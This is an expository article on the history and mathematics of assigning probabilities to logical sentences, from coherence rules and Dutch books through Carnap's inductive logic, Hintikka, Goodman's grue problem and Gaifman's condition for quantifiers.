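# Assigning probabilities to logical sentences, from Carnap and Gaifman to logical induction

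## What does it mean to give a sentence a probability?

Textbooks usually attach probabilities to events, such as a die landing on six. A smaller tradition attaches them to sentences, which are statements in the exact notation of formal logic that are each either true or false. Hosni and Landes (2023) write in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* that logic and probability began together as mathematical theories of reasoning in the mid-1800s, in the work of Augustus De Morgan and George Boole. In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to work out, from a language alone, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied how to assign such probabilities to sentences containing "for every" and "some". From 2012 researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of idealised reasoning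 as part of research on AI safety, returned to the subject to study mathematical sentences, especially those that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Sentences, proofs and models

A formal language is a set of symbols with rules that determine which strings of them are well formed. For example, a small language for describing two lamps might have two names, *a* and *b*, one predicate, Lit, and the usual logical words (not, and, or, for every, some). "Lit(*a*)" and "for every *x*, Lit(*x*)" are sentences. "Lit(*x*)" by itself is not a sentence. It is neither true nor false, because nothing specifies which lamp *x* stands for.

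A theory is a set of axioms together with every sentence that follows from them. Suppose the axioms are "Lit(*a*) or Lit(*b*)" and "not Lit(*a*)". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. Here, the two axioms followed by "Lit(*b*)" are a proof of "Lit(*b*)".

A model is a structure in which every sentence of the language has a truth value. If the world holds only the two lamps, there are four models: both lit, only *a* lit, only *b* lit, and neither lit. The two axioms are both true in just one of these. Without "not Lit(*a*)", the remaining axiom is true in three models. "Lit(*a*)" is true in two of those and false in one, so the axiom can neither prove nor refute it, because the rules of proof never lead from truth to falsehood. Conversely, Gödel showed in 1929 that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for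 every" and "some", a sentence true in every model of the axioms, finite or infinite, has a proof from them.

A machine can check a proof in any formal system, because it can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. But there can be a great deal to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof of a slightly different sentence would have been worth much less, so they used two independent tools to confirm that the sentence Alpöge had proved was exactly the accepted formal statement of the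 hypothesis. They checked the proof itself with several separate programs.

### What Peano arithmetic leaves open

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a name for zero and symbols for "the next number", addition and multiplication. A few axioms fix how these behave. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula that can express a property. By each of these axioms, if 0 has the property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many axioms, but a computer program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

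PA is also incomplete. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has sentences in its language that it neither proves nor refutes. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Addition and multiplication both matter; the theory of addition alone is complete.

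Sentences and proofs are finite strings, so Gödel could give each one a code number and turn facts about proofs into facts about numbers. He constructed a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G. If G had a proof in PA, some number would code it. PA would prove this by calculation, and so would refute G as well as prove it. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof, and G is therefore true. Showing that PA does not refute G takes a slightly stronger assumption, that PA never proves a false claim of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Adding G as an axiom settles G, but the enlarged theory has an undecided sentence of its own.

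Sentences don't have to be contrived to behave this way. In the 1970s, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a true statement about colourings of finite sets that PA can express but cannot prove.

Because PA does not prove G, there is a model of PA in which G is false. In that model, some object satisfies the formula "*x* codes a proof of G". This object cannot be any of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, because PA proves of each that it does not code a proof of G. It is instead an "infinite" number, larger than every ordinary one. Logicians call models that contain such numbers non-standard. Adding axioms to PA does not eliminate non-standard models, as long as the resulting theory is consistent and a machine can recognise its axioms.

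### The coherence rules and the Dutch book

Write P(A) for the probability of a sentence A. An assignment of probabilities to all the sentences of a language is coherent, relative to a theory, if it obeys the ordinary laws of probability:

1. No sentence has a probability below 0.
2. Every sentence provable from the theory has probability 1.
3. If A and B exclude each other, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

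*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses an equivalent set of rules, whose main rule is the identity P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). If A is provable, this becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. If A implies B, splitting B the same way, into the parts with and without A, gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), so B is at least as probable as A.

The best-known argument for obeying the rules is about betting. It goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the word "coherent" is de Finetti's. The argument treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives A probability 0.6 regards 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose this person also gives not-A probability 0.6, and a bookie sells them a ticket on each sentence at 0.60.

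| | Ticket on A pays | Ticket on not-A pays | Total price | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| A is false | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

The buyer considered each purchase fair, but the two together lose 0.20 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. If the probabilities had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would have bought both tickets for 0.80 and collected 1. Someone who breaks rule 3 can be exploited in the same way. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 but gives "A or B" only 0.5. The bookie sells that person the tickets on A and on B for 0.70 and buys the ticket on "A or B" for 0.50. The payouts cancel whatever is true, so the bookie keeps 0.20.

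John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs this result, because there would be no point in following the rules if people who followed them were just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the objections to the argument. A person with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever bookie. Alan Hájek added a neater objection. If we reverse every bet in the table, the person sells both tickets for a total of 1.20 and pays out 1, so incoherence guarantees a profit. Hájek's own repair is to suppose that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then also make a sure gain when someone offers them foolish prices, but only incoherent people will accept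 a sure loss. This repair seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the argument better read as showing that someone has priced the same thing in two ways than as predicting that they will lose money.

Rule 2 can be narrow or wide. The narrow version requires probability 1 only for tautologies, sentences that are true purely because of how "not", "and" and "or" work. "If *b* is lit, then something is lit" is not a tautology, but anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. The wide version requires probability 1 for every theorem of the theory, which closes such gaps but makes the rule much harder to follow.

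The rules do not always fix a single value. If P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, then P(A and B) may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6; Maurice Fréchet worked out the general limits in 1935. Hosni and Landes give a short proof that no formula can compute the probability of "A and B" from P(A) and P(B) alone. If A and not-A both have probability 1/2, such a formula would have to give "A and A" the same value as "A and not-A", since its inputs are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases. But "A and A" has probability 1/2, and "A and not-A" has probability 0.

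### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Nothing so far has depended on what we are uncertain about, but uncertainty can be empirical or logical. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and we can resolve it only by looking. Or we may be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, and we have not done the calculation ourselves. This uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it by thinking alone.

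People can be uncertain about facts that are already settled, whether those facts are empirical or mathematical. Émile Borel noted that it makes sense to be unsure about a coin that has already landed, so long as nobody has looked at it. Similarly, if asked for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, as they would for a roll of a ten-sided die, although the digit is a mathematical fact. The difference is that the probability of a mathematical statement can change through reasoning alone, without new information about the world. In an example from Yuan, a very large number N, before any divisibility tests, is prime with probability of roughly 1 in ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near 10<sup>100</sup>, that is about 1 in 230. Noticing that N is odd doubles the probability to about 1 in 115.

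Open conjectures are the biggest cases. Older texts, including *Logical Induction*, use the Riemann hypothesis as an example, which no longer works, but P versus NP still does. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, and the question is whether the two classes are the same. "P is not equal to NP" can be written in the language of PA, roughly as "for every program and every time limit of a certain kind, there is a network of friends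 on which the program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time."

On 3 December 2026 *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, still listed P versus NP as open and reported that researchers generally think the two classes differ. Fortnow is sure that they do, and equally sure that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". A reader replied under the post that AI may soon pack centuries of mathematical research into months, so Fortnow is betting against centuries of human effort. The reader disputes only when a proof will come, which is partly an empirical question. Whether P equals NP is a purely logical question, and someone can be nearly certain of the answer with no idea when anybody will prove it.

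### Computable and limit-computable

A reasoner who does arithmetic needs a way to calculate probabilities, so it matters what a program can compute. An assignment of probabilities is computable if there is a program that takes any sentence and any desired precision, then stops after a finite time and outputs the sentence's probability to that precision. When the program stops, the user knows that the answer is final.

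An assignment is limit-computable if a program can keep issuing guesses for each sentence that converge to the right value, though the program need not signal when they have. For example, a program can guess whether a sentence has a proof in PA by listing all the proofs, guessing "no" until a proof of the sentence turns up and "yes" from then on. Its guess changes at most once and is eventually correct, but a user who sees "no" after a billion proofs cannot tell whether a proof is still to come. No program can remove this uncertainty for every sentence, because a program can list the theorems of PA but cannot decide whether any given sentence is one of them.

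Under the coherence rules, a sentence of arithmetic can therefore be in one of two positions. If PA leaves it undecided, as it does G, the rules allow its probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and they permit a vast number of assignments, many of them unreasonable. If PA settles it, as it settles every digit of π, rule 2 requires a probability of 0 or 1, even for someone who has not found the proof. Nobody knows which position P versus NP is in. The coherence rules do not determine which coherent probabilities are reasonable in the first case, or what a reasoner who cannot yet be coherent should do in the second.

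## How did Carnap derive probabilities from a language?

A vast number of probability assignments are coherent. Rudolf Carnap tried to narrow them down to one for sentences much simpler than those of arithmetic. These sentences report or guess which things have which observable properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he spent most of his time on the project from 1942 until his death in 1970. He presented it mainly in his book *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

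### Probability as partial entailment

Carnap had already sketched the system in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), which begins with two meanings of "probability". One is the long-run relative frequency of a property, which people discover by observation, for example by throwing a die many times. The other is the support that some evidence e gives to a hypothesis h, which Carnap called the degree of confirmation and wrote c(h, e). He thought both concepts were useful and the dispute between their supporters was futile.

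Carnap's degree of confirmation extends entailment. Evidence e entails h if h is true in every possible situation in which e is true. If we assign each situation a weight, a degree of 3/4 means that h is true in three quarters, by weight, of the situations in which e is true. Entailment gives the value 1 and incompatibility gives 0. We can determine whether one sentence entails another without observing anything, and Carnap wanted the same to hold for the values in between.

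In a 1951 talk, *Inductive Logic and Science*, Carnap used the weather as an example. "The probability of rain tomorrow is 1/5" is incomplete until the speaker adds what evidence it refers to. Tomorrow's weather cannot test even the completed statement, because people will see either rain or no rain, never "a rain of probability 1/5". Some critics concluded that such statements were meaningless. Carnap answered that they were statements of logic, which observation cannot test, but that they were still useful. He said that a probability of 1/5, for example, would make it unreasonable to bet on rain at odds higher than 1 to 4.

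Carnap also expected his theory to measure only the support for a hypothesis somebody had already proposed, much as a map helps a tourist who still has to choose the route. It wouldn't discover hypotheses, which takes intuition and luck. His rules so far covered only a simple language without measurable quantities such as temperature.

### Counting states and counting structures

Carnap's languages resemble the small one for describing two lamps, and they have finitely many predicates. Different names stand for different individuals, and the predicates must be logically independent, so that having one property never forces a thing to have or lack another. A state description is a sentence that settles, for every individual and every predicate, whether the individual has the property. With one predicate F and three names, *a*, *b* and *c*, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions, from "all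 three are F" to "none is F".

Each of the language's other sentences is true in some of these eight states and false in the rest. So it is enough to give the states positive weights that add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the states in which it is true, and c(h, e) is P(h and e) divided by P(e). Any such weights give a coherent assignment, so the remaining question is which ones to choose.

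The obvious choice is to give all eight states the same weight, 1/8, and Carnap thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant this choice in the *Tractatus*. Suppose we observe that *a* and *b* are F. Two states remain possible, one in which *c* is F and one in which it isn't, and they have equal weight. The probability that *c* is F is therefore still 1/2. Carnap's own example has 101 individuals and 2<sup>101</sup> states. After 100 observations, the probability that the last individual has the property is still 1/2, whether 100, 50 or none of the others have it, so someone who used these weights would never learn from experience.

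Carnap therefore grouped the states. Two states are isomorphic if swapping names turns one into the other, as with "*a* and *b* are F, *c* is not" and "*a* and *c* are F, *b* is not". A structure description is the "or" of all the states isomorphic to a given one. It specifies how many individuals are F but not which ones. Carnap gave every structure description the same weight and divided that weight equally among its states. He called the resulting function c\*.

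| Structure | Number of states | Weight per state, equal states | Weight per state, equal structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two are F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One is F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| None is F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If *a* and *b* are F, the two remaining states have weights 1/4 (*c* also F) and 1/12 (*c* not F). The probability that *c* is F is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. After one F it is 2/3, and with no evidence it is 1/2. In general, after observing s individuals that are all F, the probability that the next is F is (s + 1)/(s + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace had found this formula, known as the rule of succession, long before.

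Learning happens because uniform states share their structure's weight with few other states. "All three are F" is the only state in its structure, so it gets the full 1/4, three times the weight of any mixed state. Carnap's weights are thus biased towards a uniform world from the start, and he regarded them as a logical replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

Carnap justified the two steps differently. Isomorphic states should have equal weight because names are only labels. If *a* and *b* are F, that evidence bears on *c* exactly as it bears on another unexamined individual *d*. Carnap called this requirement symmetry and found it compelling. He could defend the equal weighting of structures only by its consequences, since structures differ conspicuously in their logical features. In the 1950 book he declined to claim that c\* was the best possible function.

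The trouble goes back to an older rule, the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives that the evidence does not distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* illustrates it with ten tosses of a coin. After nine tails, the probability that the tenth toss also lands tails is 1/2 if we start with indifference among the 1,024 exact sequences, but 10/11 if we start with indifference among the possible numbers of tails. Both assignments are coherent, so neither is open to a Dutch book, and betting arguments give no reason to start from one rather than the other.

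### How fast to learn

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap put c\* into a larger family. Suppose the predicates sort individuals into k kinds, with each individual belonging to exactly one. A single predicate F gives k = 2, namely F and not-F, and two predicates give k = 4. If n<sub>F</sub> of the n individuals examined so far are of kind F, the probability that the next one is F is

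(n<sub>F</sub> + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The number λ is positive, and the reasoner fixes it in advance. It works like a stock of λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the k kinds before any real ones come in. With λ = k = 2, two F's out of two give (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, so c\* is one member of the family. Larger values of λ make a more stubborn reasoner:

| λ (with k = 2) | Next is F, after 2 F's in 2 | Next is F, after 100 F's in 100 |
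|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.955 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bottom row again weights all states equally. The top row sets the probability equal to the observed frequency. Carnap rejected that rule because a reasoner who followed it would become certain after a single observation.

The formula follows from two assumptions when there are at least three kinds. One is symmetry, which the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had stated in 1924 and Bruno de Finetti had used under the name "exchangeability". Carnap had read Johnson's passage and taken notes on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but had forgotten it by the late 1940s. The other is Johnson's sufficientness postulate, under which the probability that the next individual is of a given kind depends only on the sample's size and how many individuals of that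 kind it contains, by the same rule for every kind.

The proof uses f<sub>n</sub>(m), the probability that the next individual is of a given kind when m of the n individuals so far have been of that kind.

1. Take a sample with m individuals of kind F and one of kind G, and compare it with a sample of the same size that has m + 1 of kind F, none of kind G, and the same numbers of every other kind.
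2. In each sample the probabilities of all the kinds add up to 1, and only the terms for F and G differ. So f<sub>n</sub>(m + 1) − f<sub>n</sub>(m) = f<sub>n</sub>(1) − f<sub>n</sub>(0). Every extra F adds the same amount, and f<sub>n</sub>(m) is a straight line in m.
3. By symmetry, "F next, then G" is as probable as "G next, then F". This holds for all samples only if the line's starting value divided by its slope is the same for every n. Call that ratio λ/k.
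4. So f<sub>n</sub>(m) is proportional to m + λ/k. Added over all k kinds, these terms come to n + λ, and dividing by that total gives Carnap's formula.

If the slope is zero, the reasoner never learns, which is the case of infinite λ. With only two kinds, the argument fails at step 2 because every individual in the sample is either F or G. Sufficientness also adds no constraint in this case, since n<sub>F</sub> and n already determine how many individuals are not F. For k = 2, the straight line therefore has to be an extra assumption.

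Sufficientness ignores resemblance between kinds, so a sample full of scarlet things raises the probability of a crimson thing no more than a sample full of blue things does. Carnap came to think his system should account for resemblance, and his last work, published posthumously, added "quality spaces", such as a space of colours, in which some kinds lie closer together than others.

Carnap's axioms fix a family of functions, and something other than logic has to pick a member of it by setting λ. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which the owner replaces on finding a better one. He later preferred to settle the choice on theoretical grounds beforehand. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, reads the whole project in the spirit of the earlier remark, as a search for good enough designs rather than the one correct inductive logic. The Stanford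 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* reports the objection that any particular λ is arbitrary, and that this undermines the claim that the probabilities are logical. The objection is right about Carnap's original aim.

### The probability of a law

A more serious difficulty appears when a sentence begins with "every". Under c\* with one predicate, the probability that the first n individuals are all F is

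1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

The probability that ten given individuals are all F is 1/11, and for a million individuals it is about one in a million. "Every individual is F" entails every such claim, so it cannot be more probable than any of them. If there are infinitely many individuals, its probability is therefore 0.

Evidence cannot raise the probability that every individual is F, because that probability starts at 0 and dividing 0 by the probability of the evidence gives 0. After s individuals that are all F, the probability that the first N are all F is (s + 1)/(N + 1). After a million F's, the probability that the first billion are all F is about one in a thousand, and this probability approaches 0 as N grows. Every other positive value of λ has the same result. Carnap proved a stronger result about c\*, that in a language with infinitely many names, every sentence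 that mentions no particular individual has probability 0 or 1. A reasoner who starts from c\* can still learn from evidence about the next individual, but it is certain about every purely general sentence before seeing any evidence.

Carnap accepted the result and argued that it did no harm. When an engineer explains a bridge's supports by citing "very reliable" laws of mechanics, Carnap thought, the engineer means that this bridge and the others engineers are likely to build will not be exceptions. The engineer is not offering to bet that the laws have no exception anywhere in space and time. So Carnap defined the instance confirmation of a law as the probability that a new individual will conform to it. For "everything is F" after a million F's, this is 1,000,001/1,000,002. For "all swans are white" he preferred the probability that the next swan will be white, given that it is a swan.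 A person can predict this directly from the swans already seen, without using the law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, John Maynard Keynes had taken a similar view in 1921, reading "all A's are B's" as the claim that any given A is probably B.

Instance confirmation works well as an account of prediction, but it has an awkward consequence as an account of belief in laws. If one of the million individuals were not F, the law would be false, but under Carnap's formulas its instance confirmation would be 1,000,000/1,000,002, almost the same as before. Instance confirmation therefore measures how rarely a law fails, and judging whether a law ever fails requires a different measure.

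The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka supplied one in 1966 by distributing weight in a different order. Before anything else, he gave some weight to each hypothesis about which kinds of thing exist at all. With one predicate there are three such hypotheses: everything is F, nothing is F, and there are some of each. Suppose, in a simplified version, that these get 1/10, 1/10 and 8/10, and that Carnap's c\* governs the details of the mixed case. If the first n individuals are all F, "nothing is F" drops out. "Everything is F" had predicted this sample with certainty, and the mixed hypothesis had given it probability 1/(n + 1). The law's new probability is

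0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8/(n + 1)),

which is 0.58 after ten F's, 0.93 after a hundred and 0.99 after a thousand. A single exception sends it to 0 for good, as it should.

Hintikka's full system has a second parameter, α, besides λ. The larger α is, the lower the initial probability of laws, and in the limit it is zero, as in Carnap's system. By Carnap's own standards, Hintikka's system has drawbacks, because it requires choosing one more number and, with more than two kinds, giving up sufficientness. The probability of the next individual's kind now also depends on how many different kinds the sample contains. Losing sufficientness seems minor, because a sample with many kinds is some evidence that further kinds exist.

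### Which predicates?

Carnap's probabilities depend on the language as well as on the evidence, sometimes without good reason. In c\*, λ equals k. Adding a second predicate G to the language doubles k to 4, and F now covers two of the four kinds (F with G, and F without it). After two F's, the probability that the third individual is F is (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3, down from 3/4, although nobody has learned anything about G. Carnap at first required a language to have predicates for every qualitative property in its domain, which no real language could satisfy. He later required instead that adding predicates leave the old values unchanged. Keeping λ at 2 while k grows achieves this. Each of the four kinds then starts with a weight of 1/2, so F starts with a weight of 1, and the probability is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 again.

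Nelson Goodman found a dependence on language that no choice of λ removes. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) imagined someone who draws a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days ending on VE day, and every marble is red. The person expects the hundredth to be red too, and c\* gives this probability 100/101. Now let S mean "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". All 99 marbles are S. In a language whose only predicate is S, c\* gives probability 100/101 to the hundredth marble's being S, and so to its not being red. Goodman's 1955 version made the problem famous. In it, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.

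Goodman considered two solutions and rejected both. Carnap's rules forbid putting "red" and S in one language because they are not logically independent, but a language with S alone is just as admissible as one with "red" alone. Banning predicates that mention time doesn't help either, since S could instead mean "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100".

The symmetry requirement does not exclude S either. If S is the basic predicate, all marbles are S in the state "marbles 1 to 99 are red, marble 100 is not", which has weight 1/101. The state "marble 1 is not red, the other 99 are" contains two marbles that are not S, and it has weight 1/499,950. These states differ only by a swap of the names of marbles 1 and 100, so weights that are symmetric in terms of S can be very asymmetric in terms of "red". The requirement to treat all individuals alike therefore has no definite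 meaning until someone has chosen the predicates.

Goodman's paper also has a more ordinary example, which he credits to Carl Hempel. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, most people would confidently predict that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red, red. This prediction has a c\* value of about 0.15 if the evidence is treated as 96 separate balls, 32 of them red, but 33/34 if it is treated as 32 triples, all of the same pattern.

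Carnap replied, in work published in 1971, that the basic predicates should be purely qualitative, like "green" and "blue", with no reference to position in space or time. He thought choosing a good language was a real problem, but one about applying inductive logic. Goodman had already argued that the distinction between qualitative and positional predicates depends on which predicates one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", and would see "green" as the predicate that mentions time.

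The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Carnap by noting that everyone who reasons from experience has to choose concepts, so the problem is not particular to him. That is fair, but it does not show that logic alone can determine a degree of confirmation. The encyclopedia's *Historical Origins and Interpretations of Probabilistic Inductive Logic*, by James Hawthorne, reports a now widely held view that logical form alone cannot determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, who had studied under Carnap, later tried to reduce the dependence on vocabulary by using computer programs as hypotheses.

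### No possibility ruled out in advance

Carnap required every state description to have a positive weight, and he called functions that satisfy this regular. This requirement has outlasted his particular functions. Without it, a reasoner could give probability 0 to the state the world is in, and no evidence would ever lead the reasoner to it. In 1955 Abner Shimony added an argument from betting. Someone who gives a possible state probability 0 regards 0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if that state is actual, and so would sell one for nothing. They could lose 1 and could not gain anything, but the loss is not certain, so this is not a Dutch book.

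Regularity alone permits many probability assignments, including the equal weighting of states, under which a reasoner never learns from experience. It excludes λ = 0, because a reasoner with that setting whose only observation is one F is certain that the next individual will be F. That reasoner must have given "*a* is F, *b* is not" probability 0 from the beginning, which regularity forbids.

In a language with finitely many names, every consistent sentence is true in at least one state, so a regular function gives every consistent sentence a positive probability. With infinitely many names, Carnap's c\* still gives every finite pattern of F's and not-F's a positive probability, but it gives probability 0 to the consistent sentence "every individual is F". Regularity therefore has two versions in such languages. The weaker requires positive probability only for consistent sentences without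 "every" or "some", and the stronger, called non-dogmatism, requires it for all consistent sentences.

Hintikka's weights satisfy the stronger demand for a language with one predicate and no identity sign. Carnap's own languages had an identity sign, so they could express "exactly one individual is not F". That sentence is consistent, but its probability is 0, because the mixed hypothesis makes it certain that if there are any exceptions, there are infinitely many. Whenever a language is extended to express more, it gains consistent sentences to which some earlier choice of weights gives probability 0.

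### Pure inductive logic

Carnap distinguished pure inductive logic, in which the predicates have no particular meaning, from its application to real subjects. Mathematicians have since developed the pure side, above all Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and their collaborators, whose book *Pure Inductive Logic* appeared in 2015. They ask which probabilities a rational agent should adopt if it lives in some structure for a given language and has no idea which one. The grue problem does not arise here, because predicates without meanings cannot be natural or contrived. They state candidate principles of rationality exactly, then prove which follow from others and which cannot be satisfied together.

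Haim Gaifman and Jürgen Humburg published a theorem in 1971 showing that, under any symmetrical assignment over infinitely many individuals, seeing an F never lowers the probability that the next individual is F. By a theorem of de Finetti, any such assignment is an average over coins of unknown bias p. The probability of one F is then the average of p, and the probability of two F's is the average of p². An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the probability of a second F given the first is at least the average of p. The probability need not rise, and it stays the same when all states are weighted equally.

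The resulting probabilities depend heavily on the choice of principle. In 2006, Christopher Nix and Paris replaced sufficientness with a broader principle of learning: if having property A entails having property B, then observing a thing with A must not lower the probability that the next thing has B. Together with regularity and symmetry among names and among kinds, this principle leads to a different one-parameter family for languages with at least two predicates. In one example from this family, with four kinds, the reasoner is sure that one kind makes up 70% of everything and the others 10% each, but does not know which kind is the common one. After one individual of a given kind, the probability that the next is of that kind is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. However many individuals of that kind follow in a row, the probability never rises above 0.7, whereas under Carnap's formula with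 any finite λ it would approach 1. Both sets of principles sound sensible, but the only function that satisfies both never learns from observation.

Carnap confined most of his results to properties rather than relations such as "*x* is heavier than *y*", partly because in 1945 nobody knew how many structures a finite language with relations has. Putnam (1956) recorded the common complaint that degree of confirmation had been defined only for "extremely over-simplified" languages. (His better-known criticism, of 1963, concerns what a computable function can learn.) Jürgen Landes, Paris and Vencovská extended many of the results to relations in papers of 2008 and 2011. One principle they studied, spectrum exchangeability, generalises Carnap's idea that only the numbers matter. It requires that a state's probability depend only on the sizes of the groups of individuals that the state leaves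 indistinguishable.

Outside this school, *The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats probability as a system of inference, with nine rules for deriving the probability of a sentence given a set X of other sentences. Under one rule, replacing X or the sentence with something logically equivalent doesn't change the probability. The first seven rules leave open whether a sentence with probability 1 given X must be provable from X. For a regular function on one of Carnap's finite languages, it must be, because otherwise X would be true and the sentence false in some state, and that state's positive weight would keep the probability below 1.

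## What did Gaifman, Scott and Krauss add for "all" and "some"?

Carnap's c\* gave "every individual is F" probability 0 because a law cannot be more probable than its instances, and under c\* the probability that the first n individuals are all F falls to 0 as n grows. Under other probability assignments, it need not fall to 0. An example is an endless row of lamps, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and so on, in which lamp n is dark with probability 1/(n + 1)², independently of the others. The first lamp is lit with probability 3/4, the first two are both lit with probability 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3, and the first n are all lit with probability (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which falls towards 1/2 as n grows.

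"Every lamp is lit" therefore has probability at most 1/2, but the coherence rules allow any value from 0 to 1/2. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" connect a sentence with finitely many others at a time, and no finite number of statements about particular lamps entails that all of them are lit. So someone could assign a probability to every such statement, and to every finite combination of them, without settling the probability that every lamp is lit.

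### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, closed this gap in three steps:

1. Fix the domain, which is the set of individuals, and give each individual a name.
2. Choose coherent probabilities for all the sentences that contain neither "every" nor "some". These are the quantifier-free sentences. The domain and these probabilities together form what Gaifman called a measure-model. An ordinary model is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.
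3. Let the probability of "something is F" be the least upper bound of the probabilities of "*a* is F or *b* is F or … or *k* is F", taken over all finite lists of names.

Step 3 is the Gaifman condition. If the names form a single sequence, it is equivalent to a pair of limits:

P(something is F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(*a*<sub>1</sub>) or … or F(*a*<sub>n</sub>))

P(everything is F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(*a*<sub>1</sub>) and … and F(*a*<sub>n</sub>))

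For the row of lamps, the condition gives "every lamp is lit" probability 1/2, the highest value that coherence allows. It always gives "every" sentences the highest such value and "some" sentences the lowest.

The condition makes learning possible. Suppose the first n lamps are all lit. The new probability that every lamp is lit is its old probability divided by the probability of the evidence, which is 1/2 divided by (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), or (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.92 after ten lamps and 0.999 after a thousand. The probability of any law that starts above 0 likewise approaches 1 as confirming cases accumulate, because the probability of the evidence falls toward exactly the law's starting probability.

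Gaifman's theorem is that the quantifier-free probabilities and the condition together determine the probability of every sentence, however many times "every" and "some" alternate in it. The proof works outwards from the innermost quantifier. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each ordered pair of lamps, whether a wire runs from one to the other, and consider the sentence "every lamp has a wire to some lamp". The probability that each of the first n lamps has a wire to at least one of the first m is (1 − 1/2<sup>m</sup>)<sup>n</sup>. The inner quantifier is "some", so we let m grow first, and the value approaches 1 for every n. This limit stays at 1 as n grows, so the sentence has probability 1.

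The sentence "there is a lamp to which every lamp has a wire" has probability 0. The probability that at least one of the first m lamps has wires from all of the first n is at most m/2<sup>n</sup>. The inner quantifier is "every", so n grows first. The probability then falls to 0 for every m, and it stays 0 as m grows. We take the limits from the innermost quantifier outward, and each limit uses only the values given by the previous one.

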